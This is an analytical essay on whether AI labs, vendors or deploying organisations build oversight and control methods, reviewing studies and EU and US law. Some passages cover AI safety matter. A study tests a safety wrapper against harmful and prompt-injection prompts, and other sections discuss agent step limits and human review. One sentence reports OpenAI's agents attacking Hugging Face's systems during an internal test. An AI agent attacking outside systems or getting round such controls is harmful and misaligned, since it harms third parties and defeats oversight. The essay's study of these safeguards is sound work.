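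The companies had about nine papers that mentioned medical terms and nine that mentioned finance, while the universities had 53 and 36. Based on the shares that Strauss and colleagues report, roughly 16 of the medical papers and eight of the finance papers were about safety, in more than five years of research. Only four papers in the whole collection covered the moderation and filtering that companies use in their products.

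The keyword search was crude and would not count a paper about patients as medical unless it used words like "hospital" or "clinician." Strauss and colleagues also run a project that presses AI companies to disclose more, and they recommend giving outside researchers access to records from systems in use. Still, it would take a very large undercount to turn 16 papers into a substantial body of work. Labs seem to have left most industry-specific safety research to others, but that doesn't show that deployers have done it.

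### What the counts leave out

The sample has no hospitals, banks, law firms or application vendors. Its six universities include Stanford but not Duke or Michigan. Even if Michigan had been included, its tests of Epic's sepsis model would not have counted, because the search used terms such as "language model" and "transformer".

Labs also leave some of their work unpublished. The number of papers fell between 2023 and 2024 across much of the sample, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be publishing less to protect its products. Strauss and colleagues point out that records of a system in use can reveal bias or privacy leaks, so a company that studies them and publishes the results may be helping people who want to sue it.

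Deployers have even less reason to publish. Few of their staff have careers that depend on publishing papers, and confidentiality rules also bind banks and law firms.

Published papers could be a misleading guide to which side develops more control methods, because labs and deployers may publish at different rates. If labs devised 100 methods and published half of them, while deployers devised 500 and published ten, the papers would contain five lab methods for every deployer method, even though deployers had devised five times as many. Nobody knows the real rates, and counting more papers would not reveal them. Researchers would have to survey a sample of organisations about what they use.

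### How teams limit the agents they run

Between April and November 2025, for *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues interviewed 20 teams whose agents were in regular or pilot use and ran an online survey of people who build agents. Of the 306 respondents, 86 described an agent already in regular or pilot use. The research team included staff from Intesa Sanpaolo, an Italian bank, so at least one deployer has helped to publish work on this subject.

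The teams combined parts from several sources:

| Part of the system | What teams used | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 17 of the 20 interviewed teams used closed models, and 14 of the 20 used models without training them further | Mostly labs |
| Code around the model | 17 of the 20 interviewed teams wrote their own, while 61% of surveyed teams used a framework such as LangChain | The teams, and often open-source projects |
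| Steps before a person intervenes | 68% of surveyed agents took at most ten, and 47% took fewer than five | The teams' own settings |
| Checks on the output | 74% of surveyed teams relied on people, and 52% used a language model as a judge | The teams' own experts, and a technique from AI research |

These figures leave out the refusals and filters that come with a closed model, which most of the teams were probably relying on too.

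The interviewed teams said they wrote their own code because they had to connect the agent to their own systems, the basic loop was simple enough to write themselves, and some had security policies that banned certain outside software. The resulting controls were mostly familiar. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity, and identifies risks. It works through each stage by itself but cannot change the order. Another investigates faults in live computer systems and writes reports, but only engineers can change anything. A third has the same access rights as the person using it.

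Two teams had a language model judge score its confidence in each answer, then sent experts the low-scoring answers and a random sample of the high-scoring ones. The random sample lets a team estimate how many mistakes the judge misses, which it couldn't do by checking only the low-scoring answers. For example, if the judge passes 9,000 answers and experts find three mistakes in a random 300 of them, the best estimate is 90 mistakes among the 9,000, although the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 20 to 260.

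Testing was less developed. Fifteen of the 20 interviewed teams had no fixed set of test cases with known answers, and relied on user feedback or on comparing two versions of the agent. The other five built their own sets, mostly from old logs and support tickets. Some teams needed months to collect and label cases, and the sets were hard to reuse elsewhere because they were so specific to the work. Some mistakes also take a long time to show up. For example, the errors of an AI agent that handles insurance might appear only as financial losses or delayed approvals.

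One would expect this if deployers' local knowledge matters most for evaluation. But Pan and colleagues interviewed teams at companies ranging from large technology firms with their own AI research labs to startups that build agents, and several teams customise agents for clients. Many of the people writing their own controls were therefore vendors. The survey is somewhat better evidence about deployers, because 52% of the agents mainly served an organisation's own employees.

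The survey's numbers are also imprecise. Every question was optional, so only 60 people answered the one about steps and 31 the one about checking. Even if those 60 were a random sample, the true share of agents limited to ten steps could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%, but the researchers recruited largely through their own networks and events. Agents have also improved since 2025, so teams may now let them run for longer.

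### Twenty systems in detail

Jorgensen, Brogle and colleagues (2025), in *Documenting Deployment with Fabric*, looked at fewer systems more closely. They sent out more than 80 invitations over five months and documented 20 AI systems in active use. They drew a flowchart of each system with someone who worked on it and published the results in a repository called Fabric, which includes older kinds of AI as well as language models.

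In four of the systems nobody could change the AI's final output. In another four the output was final unless a check or a user's setting sent it to a person. In five systems people had to accept or reject the output, and in the remaining seven they used it as one part of their own work.

An insurer's claims system shows how much the second arrangement depends on the deployer. If a claim is simple and the AI is confident enough that the insurer should deny it, the system denies it automatically. A claims analyst decides the rest, and customers can appeal. The insurer set the confidence threshold itself, using the kind of rule that Chow published in 1970. A wrongful denial mostly harms the customer, so the best threshold for the insurer may be a poor one for its customers.

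A lender in the collection varies the number of credit officers who must review an application according to factors such as the size of the loan. Local choices can also weaken a control. One organisation bought a writing assistant with a filter for sensitive content and chose the filter's least restrictive setting.

Sometimes people checked only part of a system's output. One tool films people over 65 doing exercises and reports their physical risks. A physiotherapist checks the moving skeleton that one model draws from the video, but nobody reviews the risk report that a second model writes from it.

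Organisations decided most of their oversight arrangements in-house, usually to comply with regulations, industry standards or their own policies. Most interviewees could not name any guidelines on good practice for governing AI, and some wanted to see how others did it. Many organisations had bought their systems from outside companies, which made it harder for them to see why something had failed. This suggests that deployers configure a lot themselves with little help, and that each may be working out answers that others already have.

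Jorgensen and colleagues found participants largely through people they knew and could not verify what the participants told them. They also say the collection cannot show whether any of the controls work.

### What a deployer can add from outside the model

How much a deployer has to build depends partly on which kind of model it chooses. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of more than 45 specialists that Mozilla and Columbia University held in November 2024. Most closed models offered online come with filters or other safeguards, but teams that use open models have to assemble their own from tools that often duplicate each other or don't work together. In return, they keep control of those tools and avoid surprises when a lab updates its model. The organisers favour openness, which is partly why their account of its drawbacks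 is plausible.

Khan and two colleagues at the chip maker Intel, with others there, measured what a team can gain without changing the model at all. Khan, Kumar K. S. and colleagues (2026), in *Enmo Safety*, built a wrapper that checks each prompt for signs of danger, adds safety instructions, marks documents from outside as untrusted and screens the replies. They tried it on six models, three of them with open weights, using 225 harmful or manipulated prompts. The table shows how often each model gave an unsafe reply:

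| Model | No wrapper | Only marking outside documents | Full wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 5.3% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash | 12.9% | 11.6% | 7.1% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 4.9% | 4.0% | 3.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.0% | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 10.2% | 9.8% | 3.6% |

The full wrapper made a statistically significant difference only for MAI Code and Gemma, the two models that did worst without it. Unsafe replies fell from 29 to 16 for MAI Code and from 23 to 8 for Gemma. Khan and colleagues ran 18 such comparisons without correcting for multiple testing. If the wrapper did nothing, the chance of two or more significant results in 18 independent tests would be about 23%. The wrapper probably helps weaker models, but one run per model is not enough to be confident.

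A safeguard can also make a model refuse harmless requests. On an earlier set of 290 prompts, the wrapper left one model's rate of such refusals at 28% and cut another's from 13.3% to 5.3%. It limited refusals partly by telling the model to be helpful whenever the wrapper detected no danger, but this also made some models more willing to carry out harmful tasks whose danger the wrapper had missed. When Khan and colleagues reworded or removed those instructions, refusals of harmless tasks involving tools rose on all four models they tested, by 4 to 28 percentage points, or one to seven more refusals in 25 tasks.

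Marking outside documents as untrusted did better than the rest of the wrapper against prompt injection, leaving no successful injections on any of the six models. Restricting an agent's access only limits the damage from an injection, so marking documents adds to what a law firm could do for itself. But each model faced only about 50 such prompts, and with no failures in 50 the true failure rate could still be as high as 6%. Microsoft researchers published the technique in 2024, so a deployer who uses it is adopting a method from a company that also makes models.

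Khan and colleagues tuned an early version of the wrapper on a Claude model, and it appeared to make an OpenAI model less safe. Unsafe replies rose from 8.0% to 13.3%, although that difference was not statistically significant either. A deployer would therefore have to retest a wrapper after changing models. The paper is a draft by the people who built the wrapper, and only language models graded the replies.

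### The problem of unreliable agents

Wrappers and step limits don't show whether an agent that handled a request well today will do so tomorrow. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues at Princeton tested 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 general assistant tasks, such as finding information online and working with files, and 26 simulated airline customer service requests. They ran every task five times, and also reworded the instructions, made tools fail and changed the format of data.

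Their measure of an agent's consistency uses *p*, the share of runs in which it completes a given task. The score for that task is (2*p* − 1)², so an agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Two equally accurate agents can score very differently. Suppose each completes 80% of 100 tasks. The first always succeeds on the same 80, so it scores 1, and a firm can learn which 20 to give to its staff. The second has an 80% chance of success on every task, so it scores 0.36. It would get all five runs right on only about a third of the tasks, and the firm would have to check everything or accept failures it couldn't predict.

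Accuracy improved much faster than reliability over the 24 months of releases. Overall reliability, which combined consistency, robustness to changes and the agent's ability to predict its own success, rose moderately on customer service tasks and hardly at all on general tasks. Models handled tool failures well, but many were still sensitive to simple rewording of the instructions.

The results on confidence matter most for escalation thresholds. Newer models were better *calibrated*, meaning their stated confidence more closely matched how often they were right. But on the general tasks they were mostly no better than older models at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, and some recent models were worse. A model that was right 80% of the time and gave every answer 80% confidence would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help decide which answers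 a person should check.

Rabanser and colleagues recommend that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves beyond a trial, and demand more of agents that act without human review. A deployer could do this using the researchers' measures. Making an agent more consistent is harder, and the labs may be better placed to do it. Rabanser and colleagues take improvements in calibration and rule compliance as a sign that labs trained for them.

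Deployers who build their own tests also risk repeating the mistakes in the customer service test. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its original 50 tasks, including wrong answers in the marking key. On the full set, agents looked more overconfident than they were, because the key marked some correct work as wrong. A law firm that tests an agent on old contracts will have the same problem if its lawyers missed something when they first reviewed them.

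Rabanser and colleagues used only two sets of tasks, a small sample of what agents do, and tried only one harness on each. A better harness might make the same models more reliable, and labs have since released stronger models. The finding fits Narayanan and Kapoor's wider argument that useful applications will lag behind capabilities, so it would be worth having a group with no stake in that argument repeat the tests.

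### What agent makers disclose

A deployer choosing an agent needs to know which safeguards come with it. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public sources for information on 30 widely used general-purpose agents available at the end of 2025. For each agent, eight of the items they looked for concerned safety, such as whether anyone outside the company had tested it, and they found nothing public for 135 of these 240 entries. Information was missing most often for products that businesses use to build and run their own agents (66% of entries) and least often for chat assistants (44%).

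Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself rather than the model inside it, and all four came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight safety items. Labs therefore lead on disclosure as well as research papers, at least among companies selling general-purpose agents. Nearly all the agents ran on these three companies' models, so most vendors depended on the labs' training, whatever they added themselves.

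Staufer and colleagues found that companies selling tools for building agents mostly offered optional guardrails and left customers to set them up. HubSpot's Breeze, for example, asks for a person's approval by default, but agents that start automatically can run without that approval. Deployers therefore configure these controls whether or not they have the skills.

Companies may have safeguards that they have not documented publicly. Staufer and colleagues asked all the companies for corrections, but only 23% replied, and four made substantive comments. The index also excludes agents that companies built for internal use and those made for a single industry, so it covers neither a bank's own agents nor a legal product such as Harvey's. In an earlier edition, *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) found plenty of information about what agents could do and little about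 safety. The two editions used different criteria for choosing agents, so they are not good evidence of a trend.

| Finding | Position it favours | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labs' safety papers attract the most citations, but few concern particular industries (Strauss and colleagues) | Labs, on publishing | The sample has no deployers or vendors |
| Teams write most of the code and limits around closed models from labs (Pan and colleagues) | Vendors and deployers, on configuring | It does not separate vendors from deployers, and few people answered some questions |
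| Organisations set most of their oversight rules in-house, often for systems they bought (Jorgensen and colleagues) | Deployers, on configuring and operating | Nobody checked whether the rules work |
| A wrapper significantly reduced unsafe replies on two of six models (Khan and colleagues) | Deployers and vendors with engineers | One run per model, with no human grading |
| Agents' reliability has improved much less than their accuracy (Rabanser and colleagues) | None clearly, since deployers need the improvement and labs may have to supply it | Two sets of tasks and one harness for each |
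| Labs disclose the most about their agents' safeguards, while platforms leave many guardrails to customers (Staufer and colleagues) | Labs, on publishing, and deployers, on configuring | Public information only, with no in-house or single-industry agents |

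## Who does the law require to build oversight?

Jorgensen and colleagues found that organisations often set up oversight of their AI systems to comply with regulations, so legal duties probably affect who develops control methods. The EU's AI Act gives most of the design work to the company that supplies a system and most of the daily work to the organisation that uses it. The main American state laws on powerful models require labs to plan for risks and report them, but let them choose their own methods. Neither approach gives deployers much reason to invent new methods, and one part of EU law may discourage them from doing so.

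### How the EU AI Act divides the work

The AI Act's strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many medical devices and AI used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act, includes its definitions of the two main roles. A *provider* develops an AI system, or has someone else develop it, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority. Application vendors are therefore usually providers, as are hospitals that build tools for their own staff.

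The European Commission's online copy of the amended *Article 14* sets out two ways to provide human oversight. The provider can build a measure into the system before selling it, such as a stop button. Or the provider can identify a measure for the deployer to carry out, such as having a radiologist read every scan that the system classifies as normal. The provider can use either or both, but in each case it must work out what the measure should be.

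The provider must also supply a system that lets overseers understand its limits, watch for faults, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The provider must help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Much of this matches what Passi and Singh think overseers need, and a vendor that offered only an "approve" button would probably not comply. But the Act requires these things only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves room for dispute.

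The Act's introductory recitals, which guide courts but don't impose duties, go a little further. Under the one reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a system should, where appropriate, have built-in limits that it cannot override. This is close to control in the narrow sense. An audit log that an agent can edit would be an example of what the recital is meant to prevent.

Article 14 prescribes a specific method in only one case. If a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU countries can drop this requirement for police and border control if they consider it disproportionate. Banks have long used a similar two-person rule for payments.

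The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, choose overseers with enough training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that following the instructions creates a serious risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources, but for the purpose of carrying out measures "indicated by the provider". Banks can meet the monitoring duty by following the financial rules that already apply to them.

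The Act has separate duties for companies that provide general-purpose models. They must document their models and give information to the companies that build on them. If a model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also test it, reduce that risk and report serious incidents. These duties took effect in August 2025, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that a code of practice sets out how companies can meet them. The extra duties for powerful models address large-scale dangers and do little about wrong diagnoses at a single hospital.

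### A hospital that buys a diagnostic tool

Suppose a vendor uses a lab's general-purpose model to build a tool that reads patients' scans and records and suggests diagnoses, and a hospital buys it. A tool like this would normally be a medical device that needs an outside assessment, which makes it high-risk under the Act. The three parties then have different jobs:

| Party | Role under the Act | What it has to design | What else it has to do |
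|---|---|---|---|
| Lab | Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation of the model and, for the most powerful models, ways to reduce systemic risks | Agree in writing with the vendor on information, technical access and other help |
| Vendor | Provider of the high-risk system | Override and stop functions, output that doctors can interpret, and the oversight steps the hospital should take | Show that the system complies before selling it |
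| Hospital | Deployer | Its staffing, including who oversees the tool and how it trains them | Follow the instructions, monitor the tool, keep logs and report serious incidents |

The legal duties come closest to supporting the view that intermediaries will develop most control methods, because the vendor has the largest design job.

The written agreement between the lab and the vendor could cover much of what Barrett and colleagues want from a component safety case. But the Act leaves the details to the two companies, and a small vendor may have to accept whatever a large lab offers. The European Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. The hospital is not a party to the agreement, so it depends on the vendor to pass on anything useful in the instructions.

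Alert thresholds show how vendors and hospitals might divide the work. Wong and colleagues found that hospitals needed very different thresholds for the same sepsis model, so a vendor would find it hard to defend a single threshold for all of them. The vendor could instead specify a procedure for each hospital to choose its own. The hospital could also do more than the Act requires, such as running a silent trial first.

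### When a hospital becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, a deployer takes on the provider's duties, even unintentionally, if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, makes a "substantial modification" to one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk.

A modification is substantial if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if it affects the system's compliance with the Act and the provider did not plan for it in the original assessment. A hospital that tunes a sepsis model on its own records, as the vendor planned, remains a deployer. If the hospital retrains the model in a way the vendor never assessed, it may become the provider. It could also become a provider if it uses a general-purpose chatbot to diagnose patients.

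The original provider then has to help. Since July 2026 the Act has specified that this help includes technical documentation, explanations of known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider can avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. If a lab puts such a statement in its terms, a hospital that turns the lab's chatbot into a diagnostic tool takes on the provider's duties without the lab's help.

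It is reasonable to hold whoever changes a system responsible for the change. But the rule adds a burden when a deployer goes from configuring a system to inventing something new with it. A hospital like Stanford's might be able to handle that burden, but most could not. Hospitals can still invent methods that leave the system unchanged, such as a better test or a new way to divide cases between two doctors. The rule may therefore steer deployers towards tests and review procedures, which are mostly what hospital researchers have invented anyway.

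### The dates after the Omnibus

In 2026 the EU postponed most of these rules through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, legislators hurried it through so that it would take effect before the original deadline of 2 August. Cuatrecasas' *Proposal to amend the AI Act (Digital Omnibus on AI)* gives the original dates for high-risk systems.

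| Rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Already in force |
| High-risk uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

In the hospital example, the lab's duties as the provider of a general-purpose model already apply. The vendor's and the hospital's duties would apply from August 2028, as would the requirement for a written agreement between the lab and the vendor. The delay was mainly because technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. Legislators had been relying on standards bodies to turn general requirements into technical solutions, so those bodies may supply much of the detail of "effective oversight".

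The Commission could also reduce the vendor's duties under the AI Act. By August 2027 it must specify where existing product laws, including the one on medical devices, already protect people as well as the Act does. It can then limit some of the Act's requirements for those products, including the provider's duty to design for oversight, but not the deployer's duties under Article 26. In principle, a vendor could end up with fewer duties under the Act while its hospital customers keep all of theirs, though only if medical device law gives patients equal protection.

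The Omnibus also clarifies a grace period. A vendor that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A vendor that released its tool in July 2028 and wanted to redesign its oversight features in 2029 might have to bring the whole system into compliance first. That could delay some improvements, but AI products change so often that few are likely to stay exempt for long.

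For one kind of harm, the Omnibus makes providers responsible for almost all of the prevention. It bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The bans start on 2 December 2026, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. A provider can break the rules by selling a general image generator without adequate safeguards. The law suggests several safeguards, including cleaning training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. A deployer breaks the rules only by using a system to make such material, and has no duty to add safeguards that the provider left out. This makes sense because the material is harmful wherever someone makes it, so a hospital or law firm has no local knowledge to add.

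### American state laws

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act, and states have assigned the duties differently. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, apply to companies that develop frontier models. Both require developers to write a safety framework, review it every year, and send regulators quarterly summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Developers must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. New York's law also requires developers to register with the state, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to an April 2026 article on the legal site Mondaq. Illinois's SB 315 also targets frontier developers.

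These laws support the lab view in one respect, because they put the duty on the companies that train the most capable models. But the developers decide what goes into their frameworks and when a risk is too great, so a lab could comply by writing down methods it already uses. Kwon and Casper also point out that neither law gives regulators an independent way to verify what developers report.

Covering internal use is important because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, but it is uncertain how far the laws would apply to such a case. The California and New York laws use terms such as "extensively" without defining them. The EU's AI Act applies to systems that a company puts into service for its own use, but excludes research and testing before release. OpenAI could argue that its test was research, and a regulator could reply that the exclusion should be narrow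 because the test led to an attack on another company's systems.

Colorado's AI Act (2024) is the best-known American attempt to put duties on deployers. It requires developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in important decisions such as hiring and lending. Deployers must also run a risk management programme and assess each system's impact. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) reported in March 2026 that Colorado had delayed these provisions until at least June. The law is therefore better evidence of how a state might divide the work than of what Colorado's employers and banks have had to do. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill, but the governor vetoed it.

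Two California bills introduced in 2025 would give intermediaries a larger role in oversight. The original version of SB 813 proposed that the state approve private organisations to certify AI models, and that certification would help developers defend themselves in lawsuits over harm their models had caused. AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors enrol with the state, which would also collect reports of auditor misconduct. SB 813 could lead certifiers to develop new methods, because they would have to work out how to test for safety if developers wanted certificates. AB 1405 would do more to make auditors trustworthy than to encourage new methods.

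### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Besides enforcing statutes, the law lets people sue over harm. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose errors in a diagnostic model cause $100,000 of harm a year at one hospital. The lab could prevent nearly all of it by improving the model, for $20,000 per hospital. The hospital could prevent as much by having a second doctor check each case, for $60,000. Making the lab liable gives it a good reason to spend the $20,000, whereas a liable hospital will spend $60,000 unless it can pay the lab to improve the model.

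The answer changes if prevention needs both the lab's access to the model and the hospital's local knowledge. The lab might train the model to report when it is unsure, while the hospital chooses a threshold and finds doctors to review the uncertain cases. Suppose these measures work badly alone and well together:

| Who acts | Cost of prevention | Remaining harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
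| Only the lab | $20,000 | $90,000 | $110,000 |
| Only the hospital | $30,000 | $80,000 | $110,000 |
| Both | $50,000 | $10,000 | $60,000 |

It would be best for both to act. But if the lab has to pay for all the harm and the hospital does nothing, the lab is better off doing nothing too, because acting alone would raise its costs from $100,000 to $110,000. The same is true of the hospital if it has to pay instead.

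Splitting the damages equally helps only if the lab and the hospital each trust the other to act. If the hospital acts, the lab pays $25,000 by acting and $40,000 by not acting, so it should act. If the hospital does nothing, the lab pays $65,000 by acting and $50,000 by not acting, so it should do nothing too. The hospital faces the same kind of choice.

The law would work better if it gave each party a specific task and made it liable only for failing to do it. The lab would then have good reason to spend $20,000 to avoid a bill of at least $50,000, whatever the hospital did, and the hospital would have good reason to spend $30,000. Patients would still bear the remaining $10,000 of harm unless the law made someone compensate them. Courts would also need to know what a competent lab and hospital should have done, which is difficult for a new kind of system. Technical standards and a clear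 division of tasks, like the one in the AI Act, could help.

The parties could also solve the problem by contract. If the hospital were liable for everything, it could pay the lab to do its part, and the two would have $40,000 a year to share. Negotiating with a large lab might cost a single hospital more than that, but a vendor could negotiate once for 100 hospitals and have $4 million to share. Calabresi thought that when it is unclear who can prevent a harm most cheaply, the cost should go to whoever is best placed to pay others to prevent it. That is a good argument for making vendors liable, since they deal with both labs and hospitals. Its main weakness is that a small vendor might go bankrupt before it could pay for a serious accident.

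Real cases are harder because nobody knows the costs. Curl and Rozenshtein quote two legal scholars, Nicholson Price and Glenn Cohen, who conclude that neither the developer of a medical AI nor the hospital is clearly the cheapest avoider, but they think the principle is still a useful start. For unpredictable failures such as invented facts, it points to developers and deployers, and for deliberate misuse it may point to the user. If something is harmful in any setting, it may be best to make everyone in the chain liable.

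They also warn that rules for companies early in the chain tend to be blunt, because those companies know less about how people will use the system. Rules for deployers can be more precise, but regulators then have to watch many more organisations, some of which lack the money or motive to comply. Inspecting a few labs is much easier than inspecting thousands of hospitals, so governments may put duties on labs even where hospitals could prevent the harm more cheaply. Lawsuits will not fill all the gaps, because people may not be able to afford a lawyer, and a system can harm many people slightly without giving any of them enough reason to sue.

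### The case for new institutions

Some legal scholars think dividing duties among existing organisations is not enough. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Gillian Hadfield (2026) argues that governments lack the means to find out what they need to regulate. She disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is a normal technology that ordinary legal methods can handle. She points out that researchers can buy a car or a medical device and take it apart, but cannot reproduce the largest AI models or study how their makers built them.

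Hadfield wants three new institutions. One is a national register of frontier models, which she first proposed with two colleagues in 2023. Developers would tell the government, in confidence, how large a model is, what data they trained it on, how they tested it and what they know about its risks. They would not have to meet any safety standard to register. Companies that buy access to a model would face penalties if they failed to check that it was registered, much as employers must check that a worker may legally work in the country. If the government found a serious danger, it could suspend a model's registration, and customers would have to stop using it.

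A hospital could probably manage this duty, because it would only have to check that a model was on the register, not judge whether the model was safe. Software might make this check automatically each time the hospital used the model. Thousands of buyers would then help enforce the rule, including against foreign developers. The register would not give the hospital instructions for supervising the model, but it would help the government learn which dangers need new control methods.

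Hadfield also wants a register of autonomous agents and "regulatory markets", in which private companies would compete to provide regulation. In an earlier version of the idea, which she developed with Jack Clark, now at Anthropic, governments would set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them. AI companies would have to buy services from one of these regulators. Unlike most government inspectors, the regulators would have a direct reason to invent control methods, because finding a cheaper way to keep agents within bounds could win them customers.

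The danger is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator. Something similar happened before the 2008 financial crisis, when the companies that issued mortgage investments paid the agencies that rated them, and many ratings were far too generous. Governments could revoke the licences of lax regulators, but they would need to measure results. They could count wrongly denied insurance claims, but they can't measure results this way for an AI catastrophe that has never happened. Regulatory markets therefore seem more promising for common errors than for the rare disasters that worry Hadfield most.

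### Do duties on deployers produce paperwork or methods?

Critics of duties on deployers argue that organisations will mostly respond by producing documents. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, by a practitioner who has helped deployers prepare, describes teams that spend weeks debating whether they count as a provider or a deployer and then stop. The article argues that the real test for a deployer is whether it can show how it uses, monitors and logs each system and passes problems on. A company that passed that test would be better run, but it could pass with methods it had bought rather than developed.

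The Act may encourage this habit. Public bodies and some companies have to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect people's rights, and the AI Office has to produce a questionnaire, including an automated tool, to make this simpler. The Omnibus also lets them reuse relevant parts of an earlier data protection assessment. Small organisations will probably welcome the help, but if every deployer answers the same general questions, few are likely to discover a danger that the questionnaire's writers had not thought of.

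A standard set of questions can still be useful if it makes people look closely at their own system, as HAZOP's guide words do. For example, a hospital would probably learn more from having to list the last 20 alerts its staff ignored, and why, than from being asked whether it has a monitoring policy.

Individual deployers may not notice that reporting duties also help others like them. If hospitals must report serious problems to the vendor and the authorities, other hospitals should learn sooner about a fault that one of them finds, as Michigan did with Epic's sepsis model. Bank examiners got more than paperwork by returning to ask how banks tested their models. Curl and Rozenshtein note that the certainty of a penalty deters people more than its severity, so a regulator that rarely visits may get little more than documents, even if its fines are large.

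Legal permissions may lead to more new methods than legal duties. The Omnibus allows, but does not require, deployers to use sensitive personal data such as ethnicity to check AI systems for bias, under strict safeguards and only where no other data would do. It also lets makers of medical AI test a product in real conditions before selling it, alone or with a future customer. A hospital that wants to know whether a tool misses more cancers in one ethnic group could now run the test, or help the vendor design one before the tool goes on sale. Few hospitals may do this, but those that do will already want to know the answer, which makes them more likely to come up with a new method than hospitals that test only to comply with the law.
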